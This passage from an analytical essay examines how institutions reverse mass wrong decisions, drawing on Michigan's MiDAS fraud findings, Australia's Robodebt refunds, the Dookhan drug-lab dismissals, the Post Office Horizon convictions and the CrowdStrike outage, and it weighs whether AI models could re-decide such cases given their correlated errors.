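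The European Court of Justice can limit a ruling to the future. In *Defrenne v Sabena* (1976), Gabrielle Defrenne, a flight attendant, sued her airline for paying her less than men who did the same work. The court held that employees could enforce the European treaty's equal pay requirement directly in national courts. But many employers had believed, with some encouragement from governments and the European Commission, that it did not yet bind them, and back pay for so many women might have bankrupted some employers. The court therefore allowed claims for periods before the ruling only from people who had already started proceedings. Other women could not recover the pay they had lost in those periods, although each might have won if she had sued sooner.

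Critics can fairly object that such doctrines protect large errors more than small ones. If an agency unlawfully charges 50 companies a fee, it can easily refund them, and a court has little reason not to order the refund. If it charges five million people, the refund may be so disruptive that the court leaves the fee in place. Delay also helps the agency, because each year more people pay the fee and more later decisions depend on it.

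The European court recognised this danger in *Roders* (1995), a dispute over Dutch taxes on wine. It held that the expense of refunds alone did not justify limiting a ruling, because otherwise the most serious breaches would be treated most leniently. The court also considers whether the people who relied on the old position did so in good faith.

In *Honeywell International Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, U.S. judge Raymond Randolph proposed a remedy for delay. Courts would routinely vacate unlawful measures, and an agency that needed one to stay in force could ask for a time-limited postponement. Randolph argued that this, unlike an open-ended remand, would give the agency a reason to act promptly. In a case about pollution standards for industrial boilers, the D.C. Circuit accepted that leaving measures in force may invite delay, but said that vacating them can do more harm.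 Both the industry and the environmental groups in that case wanted the standards to remain while the agency revised them.

The objection is therefore strongest when whoever made the error also gains from leaving it alone, as Australia's government did when Parliament validated its old benefit debts. Wrongly refused claimants are in a better position in principle, because few other people make plans that depend on someone else's refusal. An agency may want to protect its budget, but that is a weaker reason to keep a decision than the fact that another family now lives in the flat.

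## Harm and distrust that grow during the wait

The waiting-time model gives every case-day equal weight, but some days of waiting do far more harm than others. If a state wrongly seizes a worker's tax refund, she loses the use of that money until she gets it back. The harm is constant if the hundredth day is no worse for her than the first. It is growing if later days are worse, as when she borrows to cover the gap and interest builds up, or when a missed rent payment leads to an eviction notice. If she goes bankrupt or dies, she has crossed a threshold, and returning the money no longer restores what she would have had.

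The same backlog does different damage under each pattern of harm. In the earlier example, there are 360,000 wrong decisions and the office can review 1,000 a day. We count only the wait after the system stops. Suppose constant harm costs each person $10 a day. Growing harm costs 10 cents on the first day, 20 cents on the second and so on, so someone who waits $t$ days loses about $t^2/20$ dollars. Threshold harm costs nothing for 180 days and then ruins the person.

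| Pattern | 360,000 errors, 1,000 reviews a day | 360,000 errors, 2,000 reviews a day | 720,000 errors, 1,000 reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $648 million | $324 million | $2,592 million |
| Growing | $778 million | $194 million | $6,221 million |
| Threshold | 180,000 people ruined | None | 540,000 people ruined |

Doubling the reversal capacity halves the constant harm and cuts the growing harm to a quarter. If growing harm rises by $k$ each day, the total is

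$$\frac{kN^3}{6m^2}$$

so twice as many errors do eight times as much damage. Under the threshold pattern, the extra reviewers save everyone in this example, but they would save nobody if they arrived after day 180, because everyone still waiting would already be ruined.

With thresholds, the order of review matters too. Suppose 1,000 people complain, the office reviews ten cases a day, and 50 of the people will lose their homes in 30 days unless they get their money back. If those 50 complained at random times and the office reviews cases in order of complaint, it will reach about 15 of them in time. If it reviews the 50 first, it will finish their cases in five days, and nobody else will wait more than five days longer. The total number of case-days is the same either way.

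The office would need some way to check claims of urgency, since everyone has a reason to make one. But handling cases in the order complaints arrive can be worse than handling them in random order, because someone who has already had to move may be among the last to see the letter.

### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's unemployment insurance scandal involved all three patterns. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud. The judge in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed written rules known as logic trees.

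When an employer's records didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person had stopped checking when the benefits ended. It ruled that anyone who didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, had committed intentional fraud. The software, which had no means of judging intent, made the same ruling for anyone who gave certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also indicated that the mistake was unintentional.

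A consulting firm had recommended that an examiner review the decisions MiDAS proposed, but the agency let the software issue findings by itself, usually at night. Staff decided some cases, but they used the same logic trees. MiDAS also spread the wages an employer reported for a quarter evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt's software spread annual income over fortnights. In 2014 the agency found fraud in more than 26,000 cases, over five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public (2015).

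After a fraud finding, the claimant had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty of up to four times that amount, plus interest. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment and then intercepted their tax refunds. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency garnished their wages. In *Automated Stategraft*, Kohl describes a former client, a disabled veteran who had collected $8,946 in benefits. The agency charged him another $43,846 in penalties, and the debt grew every month with interest.

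Many people learned of the finding only when the agency took their money. An April 2016 state audit called for the agency to explain more clearly why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The audit also found that the agency had failed to follow up when its letters were returned, as Gerdes (2016) notes in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*.

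Appealing on time did not always help. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested before the deadline, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 before considering what he had submitted. He sued on September 9. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void" and then returned his money.

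### Two years of reviews

The agency turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015 but did not finish reviewing the old ones until August 2017. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency's first big review covered 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them. The often-quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from this review.

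The rate for the complete review was lower. The agency overturned 43,928 of the 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed, or 70%, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the findings the computer had made alone and 44% of those it had passed to an investigator. Another 4,955 cases had already gone through appeals, so people had appealed only about 7% of the fraud findings, although most of the rest were wrong.

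"Wrong" here means that the agency could not support a finding of fraud. It said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but without intending to cheat. The agency had an interest in describing its errors this way. Even if it was right, someone who had mistakenly received $1,000 should have owed $1,000, but a fraud finding could raise the debt to $5,000 plus interest.

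Many of the reversals came before the agency had collected anything. It owed refunds in only 13% of a batch of 6,872 findings that it overturned in early 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency expected to refund $20.8 million across the whole review. Democrats in the state legislature objected that this left out the late fees and court costs that families had run up in the meantime. The refunds returned the fixed amount that the agency had seized, but they did not cover the losses that had grown while families waited.

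The agency had reviewed the computer's findings first and those involving staff afterward. This was a good way to find errors quickly, because the computer was wrong more often, but a person's deadline didn't depend on who had made the finding. Prosecutions also continued during the wait. The state did not drop criminal charges against 186 people until July 2017 (WKAR, 2017).

### Bankruptcies and a late settlement

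Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, owed the agency $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty. She filed for bankruptcy in September 2016 and received her discharge, which releases a bankrupt person from most debts, on January 15, 2017. The agency decided her fraud case again around February 3. Even canceling the entire debt then could not have removed the bankruptcy from her financial history. The court did not decide whether the fraud finding had caused the bankruptcy.

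According to Michigan House Democrats, the agency said 1,100 people had filed for bankruptcy after false accusations by MiDAS. They had all lost jobs, so some would have filed anyway, and MiDAS must have caused fewer than 1,100 of these bankruptcies, perhaps far fewer.

Bankruptcy didn't necessarily end the debt either. Debts for benefit fraud can legally survive it, and the agency went to court to make sure they did. According to Gerdes, it argued that its fraud findings were final and that bankruptcy judges should not reopen them. Some judges rejected this argument because the claimants had never had a proper hearing. But people in this position had a strong incentive to settle even if they had done nothing wrong, as the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Jobless Errors Forced Hundreds of Bankruptcies* points out. Two of Cahoo's fellow plaintiffs signed judgments admitting fraud while they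 were bankrupt, so it is hard to know whether their admissions were true.

Bauserman's lawsuit lasted more than eight years. Michigan law gave him six months from the first seizure to bring his claim, and the Michigan Supreme Court applied the same limit to the rest of the class. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) gives the cutoff as March 9, 2015, six months before he sued. The class excluded anyone from whom the agency had first taken money before that date, so the people who had gone without their money longest got nothing from the case. They could still get refunds through the agency's review.

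In 2022 the court ruled that the plaintiffs could seek damages, and that October the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval on January 29, 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that 3,206 people qualified. Their lawyers calculated losses of about $5.2 million, or roughly $1,600 each. Each person received their full loss plus an equal share of another $3 million, about $940. There were further awards for serious hardship. The lawyers' fees were about $6.6 million, more than the total losses.

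The extra money compensated for harm that a refund could not reverse. Plaintiffs in the federal case did worse. A judge refused to let them sue on behalf of a class. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled for the agency's supervisors because the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

### When decisions become the evidence

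An organisation can reverse a wrong decision only if it can work out what the right one would have been. Waiting makes this harder, as with the missing Australian payslips. A model can also damage the evidence if its decisions shape the data that people later use to judge or retrain it.

Danielle Ensign and colleagues analysed an early example in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). Two neighborhoods might have the same amount of crime, but the police start with records of 60 incidents in one and 40 in the other. A model therefore sends 60% of patrols to the first neighborhood. Because officers record crimes where they patrol, each round adds 60 incidents to the first neighborhood's records and 40 to the second's. After ten rounds the records show 660 incidents against 440, so the original error remains and eleven times as much data appears to support it. If the first neighborhood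 has slightly more crime, the model eventually sends almost every patrol there.

The true rates in this example can be recovered if someone kept a record of the patrols. Dividing 60 incidents by 60% of the patrols gives the same result as dividing 40 by 40%. Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction based on this principle, giving less weight to a discovery where the police were more likely to make it. The correction doesn't work for a neighborhood that no patrol visits.

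Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed a more general theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let $D(\theta)$ be the data that appear once people use a model with settings $\theta$, and let $\ell$ measure how badly a model fits a piece of data $z$. A model $\theta_S$ is stable if

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

A model is stable when no other model better fits the data its use produces, so retraining doesn't change it. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data respond only weakly to changes in the model and $\ell$ is mathematically well behaved. But a stable model isn't necessarily a good one, because another model might do better on the data its own use would produce.

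MiDAS followed written rules and did not learn from its findings, but its records would have misled a model trained on them. Suppose MiDAS flags 1,000 people, 50 of whom have committed fraud, and 400 of the 1,000, including 20 of the 50, never see the questionnaire. MiDAS records all 400 as fraudsters. A new model trained on these records learns to treat people who don't reply as guilty. According to the records, it is right about all 400, but only 20 of them committed fraud. If the agency then uses the new model, the next year's records will contain the same mistake, and training on them will reinforce it.

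Evidence from outside the system can break the loop, but only if someone can get it. Wage averaging was behind 72% of the reversals in the batch from early 2017. To find out whether these people had worked while claiming benefits, the agency needed weekly wage figures from their employers, who often didn't cooperate. The agency reversed these fraud findings unless an employer supplied the figures. This was fair to the claimants, but about 4,900 of the corrected records therefore showed only that the agency could not prove fraud. Anyone who later used those records as proof of innocence to train or test a model would be relying on a different set of guesses.

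### Trust as a limit on reversal

Reversal also depends on the cooperation of people who have good reason to distrust the organisation that wronged them. If the organisation needs information from the 360,000 people in the earlier example and a fifth of them ignore its letters, 72,000 decisions stay wrong however many reviewers it hires.

Distrust can also add too many cases by leading people to contest sound decisions. Suppose they contest 300 of these a day, and each takes as long to check as a wrong one. The office can then use only 700 of its 1,000 daily reviews for the backlog. Clearing the backlog takes 514 days instead of 360, and the total waiting time rises by 43%, to about 93 million case-days.

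The evidence that this happens after real mass errors is mixed. In February 2019 Michigan was still looking for about 500 people it owed refunds, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). That was a small number compared with the people it said it had repaid, and some of them had probably just moved. Others had tried to come forward. WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* reports that some people never received a notice and took more than a year to discover what had happened, and that the agency then contested their requests to reopen the case. In 2024 Kohl wrote that the agency was still garnishing the wages of some people who had missed the deadline.

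When the lawyers in Bauserman's case set up a website for people who might qualify, they received 9,989 submissions, about three for every person who actually qualified. Somebody had to check the other 6,783. Many of these people may have lost money before the cutoff date, so they were not necessarily wrong about what the agency had done to them. Thousands of people were still willing to ask for redress years later, at least when they could send the request to lawyers instead of the agency.

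The Dutch recovery operation offers somewhat better evidence of contested decisions. Thousands of parents objected when they were rejected after a full assessment, and most of the completed objections took up reviewers' time without changing the result. Distrust could plausibly explain why so many parents objected, but the money at stake, at least €30,000 for each parent, would have been reason enough on its own.

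National surveys can't easily measure how much trust these scandals destroyed. Robodebt's averaging ended a few months before the pandemic, and the Dutch government resigned in the middle of it. The pandemic also changed what people thought of their governments, so a rise or fall in general trust during those years is weak evidence of the scandals' effect. A better test would compare people who received a wrong decision with similar people who didn't, and track whether each group later claimed benefits they were due.

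In experiments for *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. In a 2018 follow-up, people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Choosing a forecaster to earn a bonus is quite different from being falsely accused of fraud, but the follow-up gives some reason to think that people are more willing to accept decisions when they have real power to correct them.

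Good repairs may even leave people happier than if nothing had gone wrong, an effect that customer service researchers call the service recovery paradox. In 2007, Celso Augusto de Matos and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies and found that the paradox held for customers' satisfaction, but they found no significant effect on whether customers intended to buy again. The failures in such studies are mostly ones a company can fix quickly, such as a delayed flight or a bad meal. Some of Michigan's claimants waited more than two years for the agency to reconsider its finding, and they could not switch to another agency.

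A loss of trust can also prevent an organisation from delegating decisions again, even where automation would help. Michigan outlawed fraud findings based only on computer-identified discrepancies. In 2023 the US Department of Labor issued guidance against automatic determinations without human review, according to Kohl. That December the Michigan agency's director, defending its record to state auditors, still cited the 93% error rate as a fault of the old system. The agency had begun to replace that system, which Dale (2023) called "antiquated".

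These restrictions may also do some good. The reviews suggest that human involvement reduced errors, although 44% of the findings that investigators handled were still wrong. However, an organisation may remove useful controls along with the bad ones. During the pandemic, the agency removed fraud controls from MiDAS, according to an audit reported by Bridge Michigan, and it paid billions of dollars to actual fraudsters. The earlier scandal may have made officials more willing to remove the controls, but they were also under pressure to pay millions of claims quickly, and the audit does not establish which mattered more.

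## Reversing a whole class at once

The best objection to the argument about collective irreversibility is that one correction may be able to reverse a whole class of decisions. A flaw spreads through a class because one rule decides every case, so a single correction may also reach every case. Michigan's unemployment agency spent two years reviewing fraud findings that had all come from the same logic trees, but in principle it could have cancelled them all in an afternoon.

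A wholesale remedy corrects a whole class of decisions by rule, without anyone examining each case. Suppose a pension office raises 2 million pensions by 2% when the law requires 3%. The office knows what it paid everyone, so once someone corrects the rate, a computer can work out each shortfall and add it to the next payment.

The large scandals were harder to repair because nobody knew what the right decision would have been in each case. A wholesale remedy then treats people the same way even though their cases differ, and the new mistakes harm somebody.

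| Remedy | Speed | Accuracy | Who bears the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute every case from stored data | Days or weeks after someone fixes the rule | Exact, if the data are right | Almost nobody |
| Cancel every decision | Fast, once there is a list of cases | Wrong wherever the original decision was right | Usually the public, which gives up money or convictions that were sound |
| Pay everyone the same amount | Fast, once there is a list of people | Ignores differences in what people lost | Those who lost more than the payment |
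| Quash decisions by statute | Months to pass, then immediate | Clears the guilty along with the innocent | The public, and people just outside the statute's definition |

### Refunding every Robodebt

On May 29, 2020, six months after it stopped raising debts on averaged income alone, Australia's government announced that it would refund or cancel every debt that relied even partly on averaging. It did not try to work out what each person should have paid. Officials later estimated that a simple income apportionment case would take 7.5 hours. At that rate, recalculating all 525,648 debts would have taken about 2,300 staff-years. Services Australia paid most of the refunds between July and November 2020, according to its *Robodebt refunds*. The Federal Court of Australia recorded in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that the government had taken about A$751 million from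 some 381,000 people and had returned A$707.9 million by the time it settled a class action over the scheme.

The agency refunded the debts as a class, but staff first had to open individual files to list those that relied on averaging. The list still seems to have been incomplete. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Supplementary Submission Inquiry into Centrelinks compliance program* puts the number announced in May 2020 at 470,000 debts, about a tenth fewer than the later total. In January 2025 the agency still owed refunds to a very small number of people because it lacked their addresses or bank details.

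Refunding everyone was also unfair in an odd way. Suppose two people had each been overpaid A$500. One found her old payslips and sent them in, so the agency calculated her debt properly and kept the money she repaid. The other ignored the letters, so the agency estimated his debt by averaging his income, and in 2020 it refunded everything he had paid. The public paid for his windfall, but that was probably a reasonable cost for refunding hundreds of thousands of others within months.

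The refunds did not make up for what people had gone through while the government had their money. The first settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, or less than A$300 each for about 394,000 people. Another 202,000 members of the class, whose debts were based on payslips and similar evidence, received nothing and lost the right to bring similar claims. The judge thought claims for distress had a considerable risk of failing, and saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful.

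The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal the settlement in 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Australia's attorney-general, Rowland, wrote in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that this would be the country's largest class action settlement. A judge approved it on June 23, 2026 and set aside the orders approving the first settlement.

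The new settlement lets most people choose between a flat payment and an assessment of their own losses. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the flat payment is A$1,750 for most people whose money the government took, and they need no evidence to get it. People who had paid nothing, or no more than they actually owed, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. An assessment may bring much more, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness, but according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), a medical practitioner must support such a claim.

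The flat payments should all arrive by March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, while payments for assessed claims will not begin until mid-2028. The government has set aside up to A$60 million to run the scheme. It returned the money about a year after the averaging stopped, but assessing how people were affected by being without that money will take almost nine years from the same date.

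It has long been too late to reverse the harm to some families. The settlement includes a new category for people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The judge wrote that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering the scheme had caused.

### Dismissing 21,587 drug cases

In Massachusetts, the common flaw was one chemist's testing. Annie Dookhan worked at a state drug laboratory from 2003 until she resigned in 2012. She admitted that for two or three years she had grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few and reported results for all of them. On at least a few occasions she had also turned negative samples positive. Her work could have affected more than 40,000 cases, and even she might not have been able to tell which tests she had done properly.

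At first, courts dealt with the convictions one at a time. In 2014 the state's highest court made this easier by presuming misconduct in every case where Dookhan had signed the drug certificate before the defendant pleaded guilty. But defendants still had to ask for a new trial and show that they would probably have gone to trial instead of pleading guilty if they had known about her misconduct.

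Few defendants asked to have their convictions vacated after prosecutors sent out about 21,000 letters in September 2016, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Kevin Bridgeman & others vs. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017). Almost 5,800 letters came back undelivered. By late October, defendants had filed 20 motions and prosecutors had filed 175, together less than 1% of the cases. The return address on the envelope was that of a claims company in Philadelphia, so some people may have thrown it away as junk mail. The Spanish version translated "vacate" with a word that means to move out of a building.

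Prosecutors argued that most defendants did not want to revisit their old cases. The court doubted this, because a drug conviction can lead to deportation or bar someone from public housing and many jobs long after the sentence ends. If the letters had been better, however, the state might not have had enough lawyers. Private lawyers who represented poor defendants could bill the state for at most 1,650 hours a year. At ten hours each, 20,000 motions would have used up the full annual allowance of about 120 lawyers.

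The public defenders' agency therefore asked the court to throw out all the convictions together. The court refused. It thought permanent dismissal went further than Dookhan's misconduct justified, and would be unfair to people who had already won a new trial and been convicted again. Dismissing the convictions but allowing new trials might have put people back in court who had never asked to go back.

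But the judges also wrote that a remedy is "not perfect in fact if it would take too long to be accomplished". They gave prosecutors 90 days to sort through the list. Prosecutors could keep a conviction only by certifying that there was enough evidence without Dookhan's work, and they were to ask the court to dismiss the rest for good.

This was formally still a review of individual cases, but prosecutors now had to act to keep a conviction, which previously stood unless the defendant acted. In April 2017 the court dismissed 21,587 cases (ACLU, *Massachusetts high court order confirms the dismissal of over 21K wrongful convictions*, 2017), nearly nine in ten of those on the list. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Declaratory Judgment* (2017) also recalled any outstanding warrants connected with the dismissed cases.

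Many of the people cleared had probably possessed drugs. Wrongly clearing them was fairly easy to tolerate, and a court would have been much more reluctant to overturn 21,587 murder convictions. About 62% of the drug convictions were for possession alone, and almost everyone had already served the sentence.

The dismissals did not give back the time people had spent in prison or, at first, refund the fees they had paid. From May 2020, people could seek refunds only through a class action, not by their own motion, according to the state's page on *Sonja Farak drug lab cases*, named after a second chemist who had tampered with evidence. WBUR (2022) reports that in August 2022, more than five years after the mass dismissal, officials were notifying over 30,000 people affected by the two chemists that they would share $14 million, or about $470 each.

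### Quashing convictions by Act of Parliament

The British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Faults in the software sometimes made money appear to be missing. The Post Office prosecuted many of the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon evidence. Appeal courts began overturning the convictions in December 2020, but three years later they had overturned fewer than 100. Some subpostmasters had died, and others did not want to go to court again.

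In January 2024 the government announced that it would ask Parliament to clear everyone else, and the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act became law that May. It quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met certain conditions, such as the type of offence, its date and the use of Horizon in the branch. Nobody had to apply. Ministers acknowledged that the law would probably clear some people who had stolen money, and required anyone claiming compensation to sign a statement of innocence.

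Judges normally decide whether a conviction is sound, and some lawyers worried about the precedent of Parliament doing so instead. The law also treated similar people differently. It excluded anyone whose appeal the Court of Appeal had already rejected, so someone who had appealed early and lost could be worse off than someone who had never appealed. It also excluded the about 100 cases that the Department for Work and Pensions brought against subpostmasters over alleged benefit fraud. Those cases still need individual review, and Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports complaints about how long this is taking.

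After people's names were cleared, their compensation still had to be settled. The government offers a flat £600,000 to people with quashed convictions and £75,000 to eligible subpostmasters who covered false shortfalls with their own money, and anyone who thinks they lost more can ask for an assessment instead. By the end of July 2026, the schemes had paid about £1,666 million to more than 13,300 people, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). In October, Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (2026) put the share of claims settled at 87%. Wrongly prosecuted postmasters have until next summer to apply, at least three years after the law cleared them.

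Flat payments appear to reduce legal costs. The legal costs of running the main scheme for shortfalls, where many people can take the £75,000, equal 9% of what it has paid out. For the scheme that compensated people whose convictions the courts had overturned one by one, they equal 26% (*Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026)). But convictions do more complicated damage than shortfalls, so the flat payment explains only part of the difference.

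### When the correction can't get through

Even an exact correction is useless if it cannot reach the cases that need it. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed Windows computers running its software. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after only 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then.

The repair was to delete one file. CrowdStrike could normally have done this over the internet, but many of the machines crashed each time they started, before they could download anything. Someone had to go to each of these machines, start it in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, which some organisations had stored on other machines that had crashed.

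CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors, the programs it runs on customers' machines, were working again within ten days. Recovery was this fast because each customer's own staff did the repairs. If every machine had needed 15 minutes, a single team of 1,000 technicians would have needed about 15 months to do the 2.1 million or so hours of work. In the waiting-time model, using customers' staff made capacity grow in proportion to the number of errors. A benefits agency can't do the same because claimants can't correct their own files. Ten days was still too long for some purposes. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, and restarting its computers did not get those passengers to their destinations.

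Public agencies can lose their means of correcting mistakes in a similar way. If an agency wrongly stops someone's benefits, she may have to give up her phone or move out of her flat, and then the call or letter to correct the mistake may not reach her.

### What a wholesale remedy needs

These cases suggest five conditions. The first three determine whether an organisation can carry out a wholesale remedy, and the last two determine how much it helps.

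| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can list the affected cases | Students with lowered A-level grades | Robodebt, until staff had opened the files |
| Records show the earlier state | What people had repaid under Robodebt | Which samples Dookhan had really tested |
| The correction can reach each case | Refunds to known bank accounts | Machines that crashed on starting |
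| Few later decisions depend on the class | Debts that nobody had yet paid | Places at medical school in 2020 |
| Too much correction is tolerable | Minor drug convictions with sentences already served | Medical certificates for pilots |

Suppose an AI system approves 50,000 pilots as fit to fly, and a flaw makes 1,000 of the approvals wrong. Cancelling every approval would ground 49,000 fit pilots, while keeping them all would let 1,000 unfit pilots continue flying. If the records don't show which approvals were wrong, doctors have to examine all 50,000 pilots. Wholesale remedies suit permissions much less well than debts and penalties, where a government can usually afford to forgive some that were valid.

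AI makes some of these conditions easier to meet and others harder. When one model replaces hundreds of officials, everyone harmed by its mistakes may have the same complaint, and a court can hear those complaints together. But AI also makes it easier to treat each person differently. If a benefits office publishes the wrong deadline on its website, it misleads everyone in the same way and can correct the mistake by accepting late claims. If people get their advice from a chatbot instead, one person may get the wrong deadline and another may be told, wrongly, that she isn't eligible. To correct these mistakes, somebody has to read the conversations and find out what each person did next.

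We may sometimes be able to prove that a model harmed a group without knowing which members it harmed. Suppose a biased hiring model rejects 1,000 applicants from one group, and statistics show that a fair model would have rejected about 900. Nobody can identify the 100 or so who were wrongly rejected. The employer could pay all 1,000 people a tenth of the loss, but then about 900 would get money for a harm they didn't suffer and the rest would get far too little. Courts often hesitate to reason this way, but the Massachusetts judges cited a case in which a US court approved statistical methods to set damages for nearly 10,000 victims of the Marcos government in the Philippines, because trying every claim would have taken too long to help anyone.

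### Could AI decide the cases again?

If AI made the wrong decisions cheaply, perhaps it can remake them cheaply too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

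At the later price, asking one question about each of the 18 million decisions in the earlier example would cost about $7,200. A benefit file is much longer than a test question, but even if it cost 1,000 times as much to review, the total would be $7.2 million. The work could take days, whereas the office doing 1,000 human reviews a day would need 49 years. This seriously challenges the premise that reversals must compete for scarce capacity, and the challenge will get stronger if prices keep falling.

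But old files, unlike test questions, often lack the information needed to resolve them. When Australian officials examined a sample of debts affected by income apportionment, a third of the files lacked the information to recalculate the debt. If the same share holds for the whole class, about 1.2 million debts would remain unresolved however good the model was. An AI system could write to employers for the missing payslips, but someone at each company would still have to look for them, and some of the companies may no longer exist.

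Legal authority is a separate limit on reversing a whole class of decisions. Only a court could vacate Dookhan's convictions, and Michigan has outlawed fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer identified. In Australia, nobody could have told a model which method of counting wages was lawful until the High Court decided in June 2026. Governments can change such rules, and a law might well allow a computer to cancel debts but not to create them, but passing it would take time while people waited.

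A reviewing model also makes mistakes. Suppose the original model got 2% of the 18 million decisions wrong, and a second model, also wrong 2% of the time, decides them all again. If the errors are independent, the second model corrects 352,800 of the 360,000 wrong decisions and overturns 352,800 correct ones. There are still 360,000 wrong decisions, and most of them now affect different people.

A better use of the second model would be to choose cases for human review, so that staff look only at decisions where the two models disagree. This works less well if the models share many errors.

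| | No connection between errors | Half the errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions sent to staff | 352,800 | 180,000 | 0 |
| Correct decisions sent to staff | 352,800 | 180,000 | 0 |
| Time to check them at 1,000 a day | 706 days | 360 days | None |
| Wrong decisions that nobody checks | 7,200 | 180,000 | 360,000 |

In the first column, AI cuts the review from 49 years to less than two and misses very little. As the models share more errors, the staff have less to do and the review looks more successful, but more of the wronged people get no correction. A manager who treated agreement between the models as a sign of accuracy would pick the worst reviewer.

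The studies of language models and simulated markets found that real models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that, on one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Neither study tested models on benefit files or debts, so we don't know which column applies to an actual agency.

There are two reasons to expect better results than the table shows. The second model would usually be newer, and if it made only a tenth as many mistakes, remaking every decision would leave about 36,000 wrong. An organisation also normally decides cases again because somebody has found a flaw common to the original decisions, so it can describe the flaw to the reviewing model and test the model on known examples before using it. Shared errors are a bigger problem when nobody has noticed the flaw.

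Still, 18 million new decisions by one model are another class, and a flaw in that model could affect all of them. The organisation could have people check a random sample of a few thousand before any of the new decisions take effect. That would delay the repair by weeks, but it would do much less harm than a second round of letters telling people that the correction was also a mistake.

### People make mistakes by the thousand too

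A fair comparison for AI is an office that also makes mistakes. Dookhan tainted thousands of cases without any software, partly because she reported results much faster than her colleagues and her supervisors ignored warnings about her. Australian officials misallocated wages by hand for decades.

Human decisions can also be harder than automated ones to correct all at once. No record could show which samples Dookhan had tested properly, so the courts had to presume misconduct in all of them. A caseworker who made a mistake last year cannot decide the same claims again exactly as she would have without it. With an automated system, an organisation can save the information used for each decision and the version of the model that made it. After fixing a flaw, it can rerun the old cases and list every answer that changes.

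Replaying old cases works only if the saved information was correct. Rerunning MiDAS's cases with better logic would not have supplied the weekly wage figures that the agency never collected. Replaying also works less well for people who never received a decision, such as someone who gave up after a chatbot told her not to apply.

Human officials do have one advantage in that they usually don't all make the same mistakes. If 200 caseworkers each decide 500 cases a day and one misunderstands a rule, she gets at most 500 cases a day wrong, and a colleague handling an appeal may notice. A model that misapplies the same rule can get all 100,000 wrong. The advantage disappears when everyone follows the same faulty instructions, as Michigan's investigators did when they used the same logic trees as the software.

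## How current rules rate reversibility

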